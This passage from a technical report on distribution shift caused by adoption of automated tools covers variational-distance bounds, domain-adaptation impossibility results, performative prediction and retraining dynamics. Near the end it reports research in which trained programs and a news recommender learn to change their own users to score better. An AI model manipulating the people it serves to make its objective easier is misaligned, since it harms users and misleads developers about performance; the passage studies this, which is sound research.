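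In larger systems, an even smaller adoption share is enough. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, does the same calculation for $n$ agents who each adopt with probability $1/n$, so that the system has one adopter on average. The distance stays above 0.63 however large $n$ becomes. The sum of the members' individual distances is a simple upper limit for a group, but for the 100 agents that sum is 5, which is no help because no distance can exceed 1. Kontorovich also proves that when upper and lower limits are calculated from the individual distances alone, the upper limit must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times the lower in the worst case.

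The distance grows more slowly if the tests already included some adopters. Suppose each of $n$ independent agents adopts with probability $p$ at first and $q$ later. Write $d$ for the size of the change, $|q - p|$, and $m$ for the midpoint, $(p + q)/2$. By a formula from Avital and colleagues, the distance is then, up to a constant factor, the smallest of these three numbers:

$$1, \qquad nd, \qquad \frac{d}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{m(1-m)}}.$$

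The exact distance for a rise from 5 to 6 percent is about 0.18 with 100 agents and about 0.97 with 10,000. For a rise from 5 to 30 percent, it is above 0.999 with only 100 agents. Someone who makes a safety argument by adding this distance to the failure rate measured in tests could conclude only that the new failure rate is below 100 percent.

The limit on ratios also weakens, because an event that depends on $k$ independent agents can become up to $(a/a_0)^k$ times as likely. If adoption rises from 5 to 30 percent, that limit is 36 times for two cars, 1,296 for four cars at a junction, and about 280,000 for seven cars in a row. The chance that seven given cars in a row all have cruise control on, which mattered for the phantom traffic jams, rises by exactly this last factor.

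### When people change their behaviour

The one-person bound fails in another way if people respond to adoption. Let $H_0$ and $M_0$ describe non-adopters and adopters at the time of the tests, and $H_1$ and $M_1$ the same groups after adoption has risen from $a_0$ to $a$. Now imagine an intermediate population with the new adoption share but the old behaviour:

$$Q = (1-a)H_0 + aM_0.$$

By the earlier argument, $Q$ is at most $|a - a_0|$ away from the old conditions. It differs from the new conditions only because people behave differently, and for any event $B$ that difference is

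$$(1-a)\bigl(H_1(B) - H_0(B)\bigr) + a\bigl(M_1(B) - M_0(B)\bigr).$$

The direct distance between the old and new conditions can't be longer than the route through $Q$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{new}}, P_{\text{old}}) \le |a - a_0| + (1-a)\,\mathrm{TV}(H_1, H_0) + a\,\mathrm{TV}(M_1, M_0).$$

Suppose adoption rises from 5 to 30 percent, non-adopters' behaviour changes by 0.2, and adopters' behaviour changes by 0.1. The limit on the shift is then $0.25 + 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.42$. If nothing is known about either behaviour change, the limit is 1.25, which is too high to rule anything out. When few people have adopted, nearly all the weight in the two behaviour terms falls on non-adopters, whom a developer is least likely to have studied.

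Adoption figures can't bound these terms. Doing so requires a behavioural model, an account of how people respond to their circumstances that still holds when those circumstances change. Lucas warned against hoping that behaviour will change slowly enough for forecasters to keep up. A temporary income tax surcharge, for example, would immediately raise the share of after-tax income that households spend.

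A driving-simulator experiment shows what such a model might need to contain. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how 63 people drove on a virtual motorway where automated trucks made up 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the other traffic. People spent 28.5 percent of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front when the share of automated trucks was 20 percent, and 18.1 percent when it was 80 percent.

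The way drivers followed each type of vehicle hadn't detectably changed, although they might seem to have become more cautious. They left longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every share, and the time they spent behind a truck rose from 8 to 48 percent, so $\mathrm{TV}(H_1, H_0)$ was at least 0.10. A model with separate gaps for cars and trucks could have predicted much of this change from the 20 percent condition, but a model that used one typical gap for all traffic would have missed it.

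The experiment is weak evidence that habits stay fixed as a technology spreads over years. Each person drove for about eight minutes at each share, all in one session, and was recruited through an email to university students. Chen and colleagues also cite simulator studies in which drivers did adapt, following more closely when they drove beside tightly spaced automated vehicles or when more automated vehicles were around. Even the direction of the truck effect may not carry over to real roads, where earlier studies found that people follow trucks more closely than cars. Recording the same roads over years as adoption rises would give better evidence, but Rahmani and colleagues note that such data "currently do not exist at scale".

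### Why reweighting old data can fail

A developer who expects automated cars to become common could give more weight to the test records that include them. Reweighting multiplies each old record of a situation $x$ by

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Suppose a braking system met 10,000 vehicles in tests, 100 of them automated, and the developer expects the automated share to reach 30 percent. To match that share, the developer gives each record of an automated vehicle a weight of 30 and each of the others a weight of about 0.71. The weighted average is a fair estimate of future performance if encounters with each type of vehicle still turn out as they did before. It is less precise than an unweighted average, because the 10,000 weighted records hold about as much information as 1,050 equally weighted ones.

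If only one of the 10,000 vehicles had been automated, its record would get a weight of 3,000, and that single encounter would supply 30 percent of the answer. If none had been automated, the weight would be 0.3 divided by zero, which is undefined, and no adjustment to the other records could make up for the missing data.

Xu, Wang and Nguyen (2026) distinguish the same two problems in *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport*. The first is that some weights are enormous, even though every situation has some probability in the old data. The second, called a violation of overlap, is that a situation that matters has no probability in those data. In their example from American health insurance, almost everyone aged 65 or over has Medicare, the public programme. There are hardly any comparable people without it, so weighting can't show how people on Medicare would fare if they lost it.

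A proposed alternative is to adjust the old records towards the new conditions and predict the outcomes there. When the old and new conditions overlap only partly, an analyst can adjust the records part of the way, which requires less guesswork but describes a population between the old and the new. These predictions assume that outcomes change smoothly as conditions change. Germany's old solar inverters would have violated that assumption because they ran normally up to a grid frequency of 50.2 hertz and shut off above it.

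Dropping the unfamiliar situations from the analysis doesn't solve the problem either. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on judging new decision rules from old records, points out that dropping them changes the population under study. A developer who left out automated traffic would have a sound estimate of how the brakes perform in non-automated traffic, but that kind of traffic is disappearing as people adopt automation.

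A developer also can't assume that a system that copes with one shift will cope with another. An automated car that passed its tests in snow, for example, might still do badly among other automated cars. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested three learning algorithms in small simulated worlds, changing one part of the world at a time. Which algorithm did best depended on what they had changed.

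### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that under some common assumptions no method can overcome these problems. Domain adaptation means using data from one set of conditions to make predictions in another. In their setting, a program learns to make yes-or-no predictions from old examples with known outcomes and new examples without them. A developer is in much the same position soon after release, with plenty of recordings of the new traffic but little knowledge yet of which situations lead to crashes.

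They examine three assumptions, which depend on a fixed class of prediction rules that the program may choose from:

- **Similar inputs.** Old and new inputs are hard to tell apart by looking at where two rules in the class disagree.
- **A shared good rule.** At least one rule in the class makes few errors in both the old and the new conditions.
- **Unchanged outcomes.** The same input leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, in both. Researchers call this covariate shift.

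Similar inputs and a shared good rule are together enough to guarantee success. Unchanged outcomes can't replace either of them. If outcomes are unchanged but only one of the other two assumptions is made, then for any method and any amount of data, there is a case that satisfies both assumptions made where the method has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time. The result for unchanged outcomes and similar inputs holds for broad classes of rules, including simple cut-offs.

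The proof builds two possible worlds with the same old examples and the same new inputs, so the program makes the same predictions in both. But every new input that leads to "yes" in one world leads to "no" in the other. The program's error rates on the new inputs therefore add up to 1 across the two worlds, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The assumption of unchanged outcomes still holds, because no input appears in both the old and the new data to contradict it.

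More data of the same sort wouldn't help bound the shift. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make this point about AI regulation in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, using an epidemic as an example. The same number of recorded cases may result from many infections that doctors mostly miss or from a few that they mostly detect, and counting more cases can't show which.

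Ben-David and colleagues also give two examples about reweighting, retold here with invented traffic. A program decides whether it is safe to merge based only on traffic density, measured from 0 to 1. In the old records, all densities were equally common. Merging was safe below 0.7, unsafe from 0.7 to 0.9, and safe again above 0.9, where cars barely moved. The program can only learn to merge below a single cut-off. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong for the 10 percent of cases above 0.9.

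Then adoption pushes the density above 0.9 all day. The program could keep its cut-off, or reweight the old records so that only those above 0.9 count, which would move the cut-off to 1.

| What happens above 0.9 after adoption | Keep the old cut-off | Reweight the old records |
|---|---|---|
| Merging is still safe | Always wrong | Always right |
| Merging is now unsafe | Always right | Always wrong |

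Merging might become unsafe if, for example, automated cars closed the gaps that human drivers used to leave. The old records and the new density readings are the same in both rows, so the developer can't use them to tell which choice is better. In the second row, outcomes have changed. The theorem's construction avoids this change in outcomes by mixing old and new inputs so finely that they never coincide.

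The theorems concern the worst case, and that fine mixing is artificial because nearly identical situations in real traffic usually have similar outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that adaptation clearly works in practice, and *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) notes that well-chosen assumptions can give informative guarantees. But even strong assumptions may not be enough when data is limited. According to Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the data required can still grow without limit as the number of possible situations grows.

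The theorems also don't apply once a developer has outcomes from the new conditions. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David, 2010) shows how best to combine those outcomes with old data. With voluntary adoption, however, they come only after people have adopted the tool, which is too late to bound the shift in advance.

### Unknown shares, unplanned uses and updates

A developer may not know the numbers to put into the inequality. Published figures for AI use in the United States range from about a quarter of businesses to firms that employ 78 percent of the workforce. For a tool tested at 5 percent adoption, the first term alone could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.73. If adoption can jump from 7 to 96 percent after a small improvement, as in the earlier example, that term allows a shift of 0.89.

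Even an accurate adoption share doesn't show how adopters use the tool. ChatGPT is a general-purpose program, and testing its answers would not have shown what it would do to cover letters on a freelancing site. Unplanned uses make $M$ itself unknown. Lyu and colleagues point out that studies of automated cars can reach different conclusions at similar adoption shares because they take the cars' behaviour from different sources.

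A software update can change $M$ without changing the share of adopters. If 30 percent of drivers have the same system and the company updates it overnight, the term $a\,\mathrm{TV}(M_1, M_0)$ can go from 0 to as much as 0.3. Human drivers rarely all change their habits at once. Because the adopters' cars all receive the same update, any new fault could appear in every updated car that encounters the same situation.

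Evidence about one version of driving software may not apply to the next. To show with 95 percent confidence that fatal crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If 100,000 cars each cover 1,000 miles a month, that takes three months. With monthly updates, each version would be replaced before the fleet had driven enough miles to show this for that version alone.

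*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many new fatality-free miles a car needs after a software update or a move to another city, if the assessor gives some credit to the car's earlier record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats a change from winter to summer similarly. The two seasons have different probability distributions of situations, and the assessor starts with a stated level of confidence that the chance of failure is low in each. That confidence needs a basis, such as engineering judgement or past records. Records of last summer's traffic are a reasonable guide to next summer's, but a city where 5 percent of cars are automated has no record of its traffic at 60 percent.

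### When a large shift does little harm

A large shift doesn't have to cause a large loss. In the example with 100 agents, the distance of 0.994 means only that at least one agent is almost certainly automated. A traffic light that only counts cars might work exactly as before. Kontorovich uses a standard result that summarising data never increases the total variation distance. If a system responds only to a count or an average, the relevant shift is in that summary, and it may be small or zero.

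Averages over many independent people are especially predictable. Suppose each of $n$ people puts a load between 0 and 1 on a system, and adopters and non-adopters each behave as before. The expected average load changes by at most $|a - a_0|$, however many people there are. A result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the actual average strays from the expected one:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\text{average} - \text{expected}| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

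For 10,000 people, the chance that the average load differs from its expected value by 0.02 or more is below 0.0007. If adoption rises from 5 to 30 percent, an engineer can therefore plan for an average load up to 0.27 above the old expected value, even though the total variation distance for the whole group is practically 1.

Predicting the average relies mainly on independence between people, which is lost when their heaters are synchronised. Even a correlation too weak to notice between any two people can make the average far less predictable. Bounding the loss also requires that it depend smoothly on the average, but a small, well-predicted rise in load may have no effect for years and then trip a circuit breaker.

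### Assumptions that would restore a useful bound

Several different assumptions can make a bound informative again.

| Assumption | What it limits | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption stays below a known level | The term $\lvert a - a_0\rvert$ | A jump in adoption |
| Behaviour changes by at most a known amount | The other two terms of the inequality | New habits, new uses or a software update |
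| Tests included adopters, and the danger involves only $k$ people who adopt independently and behave as before | The rise in risk, to $(a/a_0)^k$ times | Adopters who cluster together |
| People act almost independently, and loss depends smoothly on their average | The change in expected loss | A shared signal or a sharp threshold |
| Outcomes are unchanged, and no situation becomes more than $B$ times as likely | The error of reweighted estimates | Situations that never occurred in the old data |

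The last row comes from *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, 2026), which proves a guarantee for one form of reweighting. The guarantee also requires the risk to vary fairly smoothly from one situation to the next. The possible error grows in proportion to $B$ and shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, which is the number of independent records that would hold the same information. If $B$ doubles, keeping the possible error the same therefore takes about four times as much data. Consecutive records from the same road count for less than the same number from separate places, because each resembles the last.

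Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, presents a bound for prediction programs that needs fewer conditions. Leaving out sampling error, it amounts to

$$\text{new error} \le \text{old error} + \text{average change in outcomes} + \mathrm{TV}(\text{old inputs}, \text{new inputs}).$$

A developer can estimate the last term from recordings of the new conditions, at least for simple inputs. Estimating the middle term requires either outcomes from those conditions or a reason to think that the same situations still lead to the same outcomes.

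The third row of the table shows how much the bound depends on the adoption level during the test. For a collision that involves two cars, if adoption will not go above 30 percent, the risk could be up to 36 times the risk measured in a test at 5 percent adoption, or up to four times the risk measured in a test at 15 percent.

It is much harder to justify a limit on how far behaviour will change than a limit on adoption or on the number of cars in a collision. A company can cap adoption if it controls sales, and engineers can often work out how many cars a collision involves. Guarantees for retraining depend on a similar limit on how strongly conditions respond when a developer deploys a different model.

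## Can retraining keep up with the shift?

Developers usually deal with distribution shift by collecting recent data and retraining the model. This works well for shifts that would have happened without the model, such as a change of season. But if the model helped cause the shift, the retrained model may cause another one. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model only if people respond weakly enough to each change in the model, and their combined response can grow as more people adopt the model.

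### A forecast that changes what it predicts

Suppose an app forecasts how much petrol a town will buy each day, in thousands of litres. When the forecast is high, drivers with the app worry about a shortage and fill up early. If the forecast is $\theta$, average sales are

$$10 + \varepsilon\theta, \qquad \varepsilon = 1.5a.$$

The numbers are invented. $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the response, which grows with the adoption share $a$ because only adopters see the forecast. Each week, the developer retrains the app by setting the forecast to the past week's average sales.

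| Forecast | $a = 1/3$ | $a = 0.6$ | $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 week | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 2 weeks | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| After 3 weeks | 17.5 | 27.1 | 36.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | 100 | grows without limit |

With a third of drivers using the app, the forecast approaches 20, which is correct because a forecast of 20 leads to average sales of 20. At 80 percent adoption, each correction is 1.2 times the previous one and the forecast never catches up with sales. The threshold between these outcomes is two-thirds adoption, where $\varepsilon = 1$. In a real town, sales would stop rising once drivers' tanks were full, but the forecasts would be wrong until then.

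Retraining also gets slower as adoption approaches the dividing line. At one-third adoption, the forecast takes seven weeks to come within 1 percent of its final level, and at 60 percent adoption it takes 44 weeks.

Suppose the forecast has settled at 20 and adoption then jumps from a third to 80 percent. The next three forecasts are 34, 50.8 and 71. The developer's retraining method hasn't changed, so the rise in adoption alone has made it stop working.

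### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) developed a general theory of such cases in the paper that introduced performative prediction. The theory uses a distribution map, a function $\mathcal{D}$ that takes a model's settings $\theta$ and gives the operating conditions $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that result from deploying the model. For the petrol app, $\theta$ is the forecast, a single number, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of daily sales after that forecast.

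Let the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measure how badly the model does on a case $z$. The performative risk is the average loss in the conditions that the model itself produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the conditions its own deployment produces:

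$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model, so repeated retraining can converge to it. But a stable model isn't necessarily optimal. Suppose a lender forecasts that a borrower will repay with probability $0.5 + \theta$. A higher forecast lowers the interest rate, which makes repayment easier, so the true probability is $0.6 + 0.3\theta$.

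| | Forecast | Borrowers who repay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal model | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal forecast is too high but has the smaller error, because the high forecast leads more people to repay, and outcomes are easier to predict when most people do the same thing. The example adapts one by Perdomo and colleagues, who also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when conditions respond weakly to the model and the loss meets certain requirements.

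Finding the optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data that follow its deployment. To check whether it is optimal, the developer would have to know what would follow from deploying every other model.

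### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much conditions can change when the model changes:

$$W_1\bigl(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\bigr) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert.$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If daily sales change from exactly 10 to exactly 10.1, the earth mover's distance is only 0.1, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

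The other two symbols describe the slope of the loss, which is how quickly the loss changes as the developer adjusts the model's settings. The smoothness $\beta$ is the most that this slope can change when a setting or a data point moves by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ is the least that it must change when a setting moves by one unit, so a large $\gamma$ means the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum. For squared error in the petrol example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$.

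To see why the theorem holds, take two models a distance $d$ apart. The conditions they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Retraining in the first set of conditions finds the point where the slope is zero. In the second set, the slope at that point is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since the slope changes by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the new minimum can be no further away than

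$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,d.$$

One round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is below 1, the gap keeps shrinking, and every starting point leads to the same stable model.

When $\varepsilon$ is at or above the limit, retraining can fail to converge. A stable model may not even exist if people respond suddenly. Suppose everyone avoids a road when an app forecasts at least a 50% chance of a jam, and the road jams otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate forever between 100% and 0%.

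The theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same conditions, which stops being true when adoption rises. If non-adopters don't respond to the model at all, conditions are a mixture of a fixed part with weight $1-a$ and a responsive part with weight $a$. The sensitivity is then at most $a\varepsilon_1$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the sensitivity of adopters alone, and convergence is guaranteed only while

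$$a < \frac{\gamma}{\beta\varepsilon_1}.$$

In the petrol example, $\varepsilon_1 = 1.5$, so the limit is two thirds. If adopters' purchases also made non-adopters hurry to buy petrol, the limit would be lower.

Smaller updates can fix some retraining failures. Suppose a high forecast kept drivers away, so that sales averaged $10 - 1.2\theta$. Weekly retraining from a forecast of 5 would then give forecasts of 4, 5.2 and 3.76, and the swings would keep growing. Moving the forecast only halfway to each new average would give 4.5 and then 4.55, which is almost exactly the stable value. At 80 percent adoption, however, half steps would slow the runaway rise but not stop it.

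A penalty on large forecasts can stop that rise by increasing $\gamma$. If the developer divides each new average by 1.5, the forecast settles at 33.3. Sales at that forecast average 50, so retraining converges, but to a forecast that is a third too low.

With finite samples, the guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be below half the original limit, and the number of records needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of variables in a record.

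Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation with 18,357 people from a credit-scoring dataset. The simulated applicants could alter three of their ten recorded characteristics, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants made small changes and failed to converge when they made large ones. Gradually adjusting the model also converged for small changes, even though none of the tested cases met the theorem's condition for that method. The condition was therefore stricter than necessary in this simulation, but the researchers chose how applicants would react.

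### Slow reactions and outside changes

The petrol example assumes that drivers react fully within a week. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a lender's model treats them. They describe a model of gradual change in which only part of the population responds in each round:

$$Q_t = \lambda Q_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t).$$

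Here $Q_t$ is the distribution of conditions in round $t$, and $\lambda$ is the share that stays as it was. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and 80 percent adoption, the petrol forecasts are 10, 11.2 and 12.4 instead of 10, 22 and 36.4. Each correction is still larger than the one before, but only by 2 percent. At one-third adoption, each would be 5 percent smaller. Because sales vary from day to day, a developer might need many weeks to tell whether the corrections are growing or shrinking.

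Conditions may also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic extend the definitions of stability and optimality to targets that move over time, and work out when repeated retraining can follow them. In the petrol example, suppose the town's basic demand grows by 1 each week, so the 10 becomes 11, then 12. The weekly forecast then ends up too low by

$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which is 2 at one-third adoption and 10 at 60 percent. The outside change is the same in both cases, but adoption makes retraining lag further behind it.

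### Estimating the response

A developer could try to estimate how people respond instead of waiting for retraining to converge. At one-third adoption, a forecast of 10 leads to sales of 15, and a forecast of 15 leads to sales of 17.5. From these two results, the developer can calculate that $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and move straight to a forecast of 20.

The shortcut fails if adoption changes in the meantime. If it rises to 40 percent before the second forecast, sales that week are 19 instead of 17.5. The developer would then estimate $\varepsilon$ as 0.8 and set the forecast to 35, although the stable value at 40 percent adoption is 25. Part of the rise in sales came from new adopters, but the calculation attributes all of it to the forecast.

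Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the problem for models that make a separate prediction about each person. They show that a model trained on data collected while an old model was deployed makes larger errors once a different model is deployed. This extra error grows the more strongly people respond to the predictions and the more the two deployed models' predictions differ. More data of the same kind would not remove it.

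They recommend recording each prediction along with the person's characteristics and the eventual outcome. Even then, if a lender always gives the same forecast to people with the same records, the lender can't tell from the data whether the forecast or the record caused them to default. Adding some randomness to the predictions can separate the two effects, as can certain other model features, such as limiting predictions to a few distinct values.

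Their method assumes that a prediction about one person affects only that person's outcome, and they leave effects on other people to later work. The method would suit a lender better than a route app, whose advice to one driver changes the traffic for others.

### When badly served users leave

People can also respond to a model by leaving, and the developer then loses the data needed to improve it for them. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) study this in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. In their model, the expected number of users in a group changes according to

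$$N_{t+1} = r_t N_t + b,$$

where $r_t$ is the share of existing users who stay and $b$ is the number of newcomers in each period.

Suppose two groups each gain 100 newcomers a month. Each month the model is right about 90 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, and only the users it is right about stay. The groups settle at 1,000 and 200 members. The average error among users falls from 30 percent, when the groups were the same size, to about 17 percent, even though the model hasn't become more accurate for either group.

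Retraining can make the imbalance worse. A developer who minimises the average error gives more weight to the larger group. The model then improves for that group and gets worse for the smaller one, so more of the smaller group's members leave. Zhang and colleagues prove that once a group's share starts to fall, it will keep falling, provided that a growing share always brings a group better service and keeps more of its members. Their proof also assumes that the groups' initial sizes are proportional to their numbers of newcomers and that both groups are growing at first.

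Several common fairness rules, including equal approval rates and equal false-positive rates, don't prevent this. Requiring equal error rates prevents it when errors drive people away. If rejections drove them away instead, a different rule would be needed. Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data and on a dataset about people's incomes, but had to simulate the departures because the dataset doesn't record any.

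### When users choose between services

Someone who leaves one service may join another, which then learns to serve people like them. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study this process in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. Groups of users move towards services with lower errors while each service adjusts its model to its current users, and none of them plan ahead or coordinate.

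They prove that the total error across all users never increases. This total works like the potential function for drivers choosing routes, which falls whenever a driver switches to a faster road. In almost every stable equilibrium, each group uses a single service. The exceptions occur only when several services are equally good for the same group and no service could be better for it.

The market can still settle in a poor arrangement. Suppose the ideal settings for three groups are 0, 1 and 5, the groups make up 45, 45 and 10 percent of users, and error is the squared distance from the ideal. With two services, total error is lowest when one serves the first two groups and the other serves the third. But if one service starts with the first group and the other with the remaining two, no group gains by switching. The total error is then nearly six times as high, and retraining won't reduce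 it.

Adding services tends to reduce total error. In simulations with 50 groups, total error fell as services split in two, although some groups ended up worse off. Dean and colleagues also used real Californian census data to simulate three services predicting the commuting times of six racial groups. They simulated the groups' movements between services, and each group again ended up with one service.

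### When applicants look for an easy approval

Dean's model assumes that users want accurate predictions, but someone with a forged banknote wants a bank that will accept it. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies people who can't change their characteristics but can choose whichever service will approve them. Each service has data only on the people who choose it.

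In their simplest example, two banks each accept a different kind of forgery. Forgers go to the bank that accepts their notes, and each bank retrains on the notes it has just received. Each bank learns to reject the forgeries it has been getting, but its new rule accepts the other kind, so the forgers swap banks. After the next retraining they swap back, and this continues indefinitely.

Each bank can fix this by continuing to use old data. Shekhtman and Dean give past records a weight that shrinks with age but never reaches zero, and prove that the services then stop making errors about their users after a finite number of rounds. Good applicants end up with a service that approves them, and bad applicants leave.

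The proof relies on three assumptions: some available rule classifies everyone correctly, applicants know which services will approve them, and a service keeps its current rule unless a different one would reduce its errors. Because a perfect rule exists, a service can correctly classify every case it has stored, however little weight that case has. With a finite number of applicants, it must eventually stop encountering new cases that its rule misclassifies.

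In a simulation with five banks and image data on real and forged banknotes, two of the banks kept exchanging forgers when they used only the latest data. When the banks also used data from earlier rounds, the system settled after four rounds. A simulation of fraudulent account applications settled after seven rounds, but the researchers had first removed the records that a simple rule misclassified, to ensure that a perfect rule existed.

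Memory works here because a forged note is still forged next month, so old records remain true. For the petrol app, sales of 10 after a forecast of zero and sales of 22 after a forecast of 10 are both correct records, but no single forecast fits both. Data from before a rise in adoption could therefore hinder retraining.

### When a model never sees most users

A service may do well with its own users but be unable to serve anyone else. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) calls this overspecialisation. In the paper's model, a user chooses a habitual favourite with probability $\tau$ and otherwise chooses the service with the lowest error. Services update their models a little after each user.

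They prove that when $\tau$ is at least one half, there are markets in which some service ends up with an arbitrarily large error over the whole population, even though some model would serve everyone well. Retraining converges in these markets, but to a model that fits one group. The theorem doesn't mean that this happens in every market with loyal users.

Any tool whose users might change suddenly faces this risk. If a competitor closed, its customers could move to a service that had no data on people like them, and the service's low error rate on its existing users would be a poor guide to how well it would work for the new ones.

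Narang and colleagues propose probing, in which a service sends sample questions to its competitors' models and trains partly on their answers. They note that language model developers already do something similar, called distillation. Probing helps if most competitors are good, if the service knows of one good competitor, or if it knows which competitor each type of user prefers. In the last case, it can ask each competitor about the users that competitor serves best, so none has to be good at everything.

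Researchers tested probing on census records of 38,221 people in Alabama, using five services that predicted whether someone had a job. One overspecialised service was right about 60 percent of the time across the whole population. With probing, it reached about 78 percent, roughly 1 percentage point below a model trained on everyone. About 50 questions were enough to get most of the gain. Probing also reduced errors in predicting film ratings, but in both tests the researchers assigned users' favourite services by grouping similar people.

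A service that trains on competitors' answers can also copy their mistakes, and the answers may go out of date. The proofs cover only fairly simple models and a single round of questions at the start. Narang and colleagues warn that the process might become unstable if services kept questioning one another while they were all changing.

### Learners that gain by changing their users

A recommendation system can improve its score by predicting users' clicks better or by making users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call endogenous shift "auto-induced distributional shift". They asked whether some training methods are more likely than others to exploit it.

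In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training, which corrects only the current error, almost never led programs to use this trick.

Population-based training often produced programs that made their own future easier. It trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that has made its own future easier scores better later, so it is more likely to be kept. The goal was the same under both methods, so a developer could introduce the problem just by changing how the program learns.

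They then simulated a news service in which seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. With population-based training, the system predicted clicks more accurately, and readers' interests and the mix of readers both changed faster. The readership typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Some of this also happened with ordinary training, because the simulation was built to allow it.

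Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the copies between separate environments, so that a copy wouldn't benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A company selects in a similar way when it repeatedly releases several versions and keeps the one with the best results from live users. It could then favour a version that drives away the users it predicts badly.

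### What the 2026 research leaves unsolved

Kehrenberg and colleagues identify people's slow reactions as a basic obstacle to retraining. Without a good simulation of how people respond, a developer has to wait for real people to adapt before each round of retraining, and finding a good model could take impractically long. The researchers write that they "know of no solution to this problem."

Outcomes can be slow to arrive. A lender can see at once that applicants' records have changed, but may wait years to learn whether the applicants are more likely to repay. The delay matters most when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, because new inputs alone don't show what the retrained model should predict.

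There is also little real evidence to test the theory against. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real conditions change across a range of deployed models. Collecting one would mean deploying many models on real people, which could be expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead take a fixed dataset and add an invented rule for how people react, as the credit, banknote and census simulations do.

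Methods that aim for the optimal model need stronger assumptions. One of them, PerfGD, uses the results of earlier updates to estimate how conditions will respond to the next update. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) says that proving guarantees for PerfGD under weaker assumptions is an open problem.

Even a perfect record of how people responded to past models would cover only the adoption levels that had already occurred. To prepare for higher levels, a developer has to simulate them, for example by training the system across many adoption levels before release.

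## Can a system be designed to work at any level of adoption?

A traffic controller can work fairly well over a range of adoption shares if its developer trains it across that range. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) tests this approach in a simulation based on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then into one. Traffic flows freely as long as no more than about 2,300 vehicles arrive an hour. When many more arrive, the merge jams, only about 1,550 an hour get through, and the jam lasts until arrivals have stayed low for a long time.

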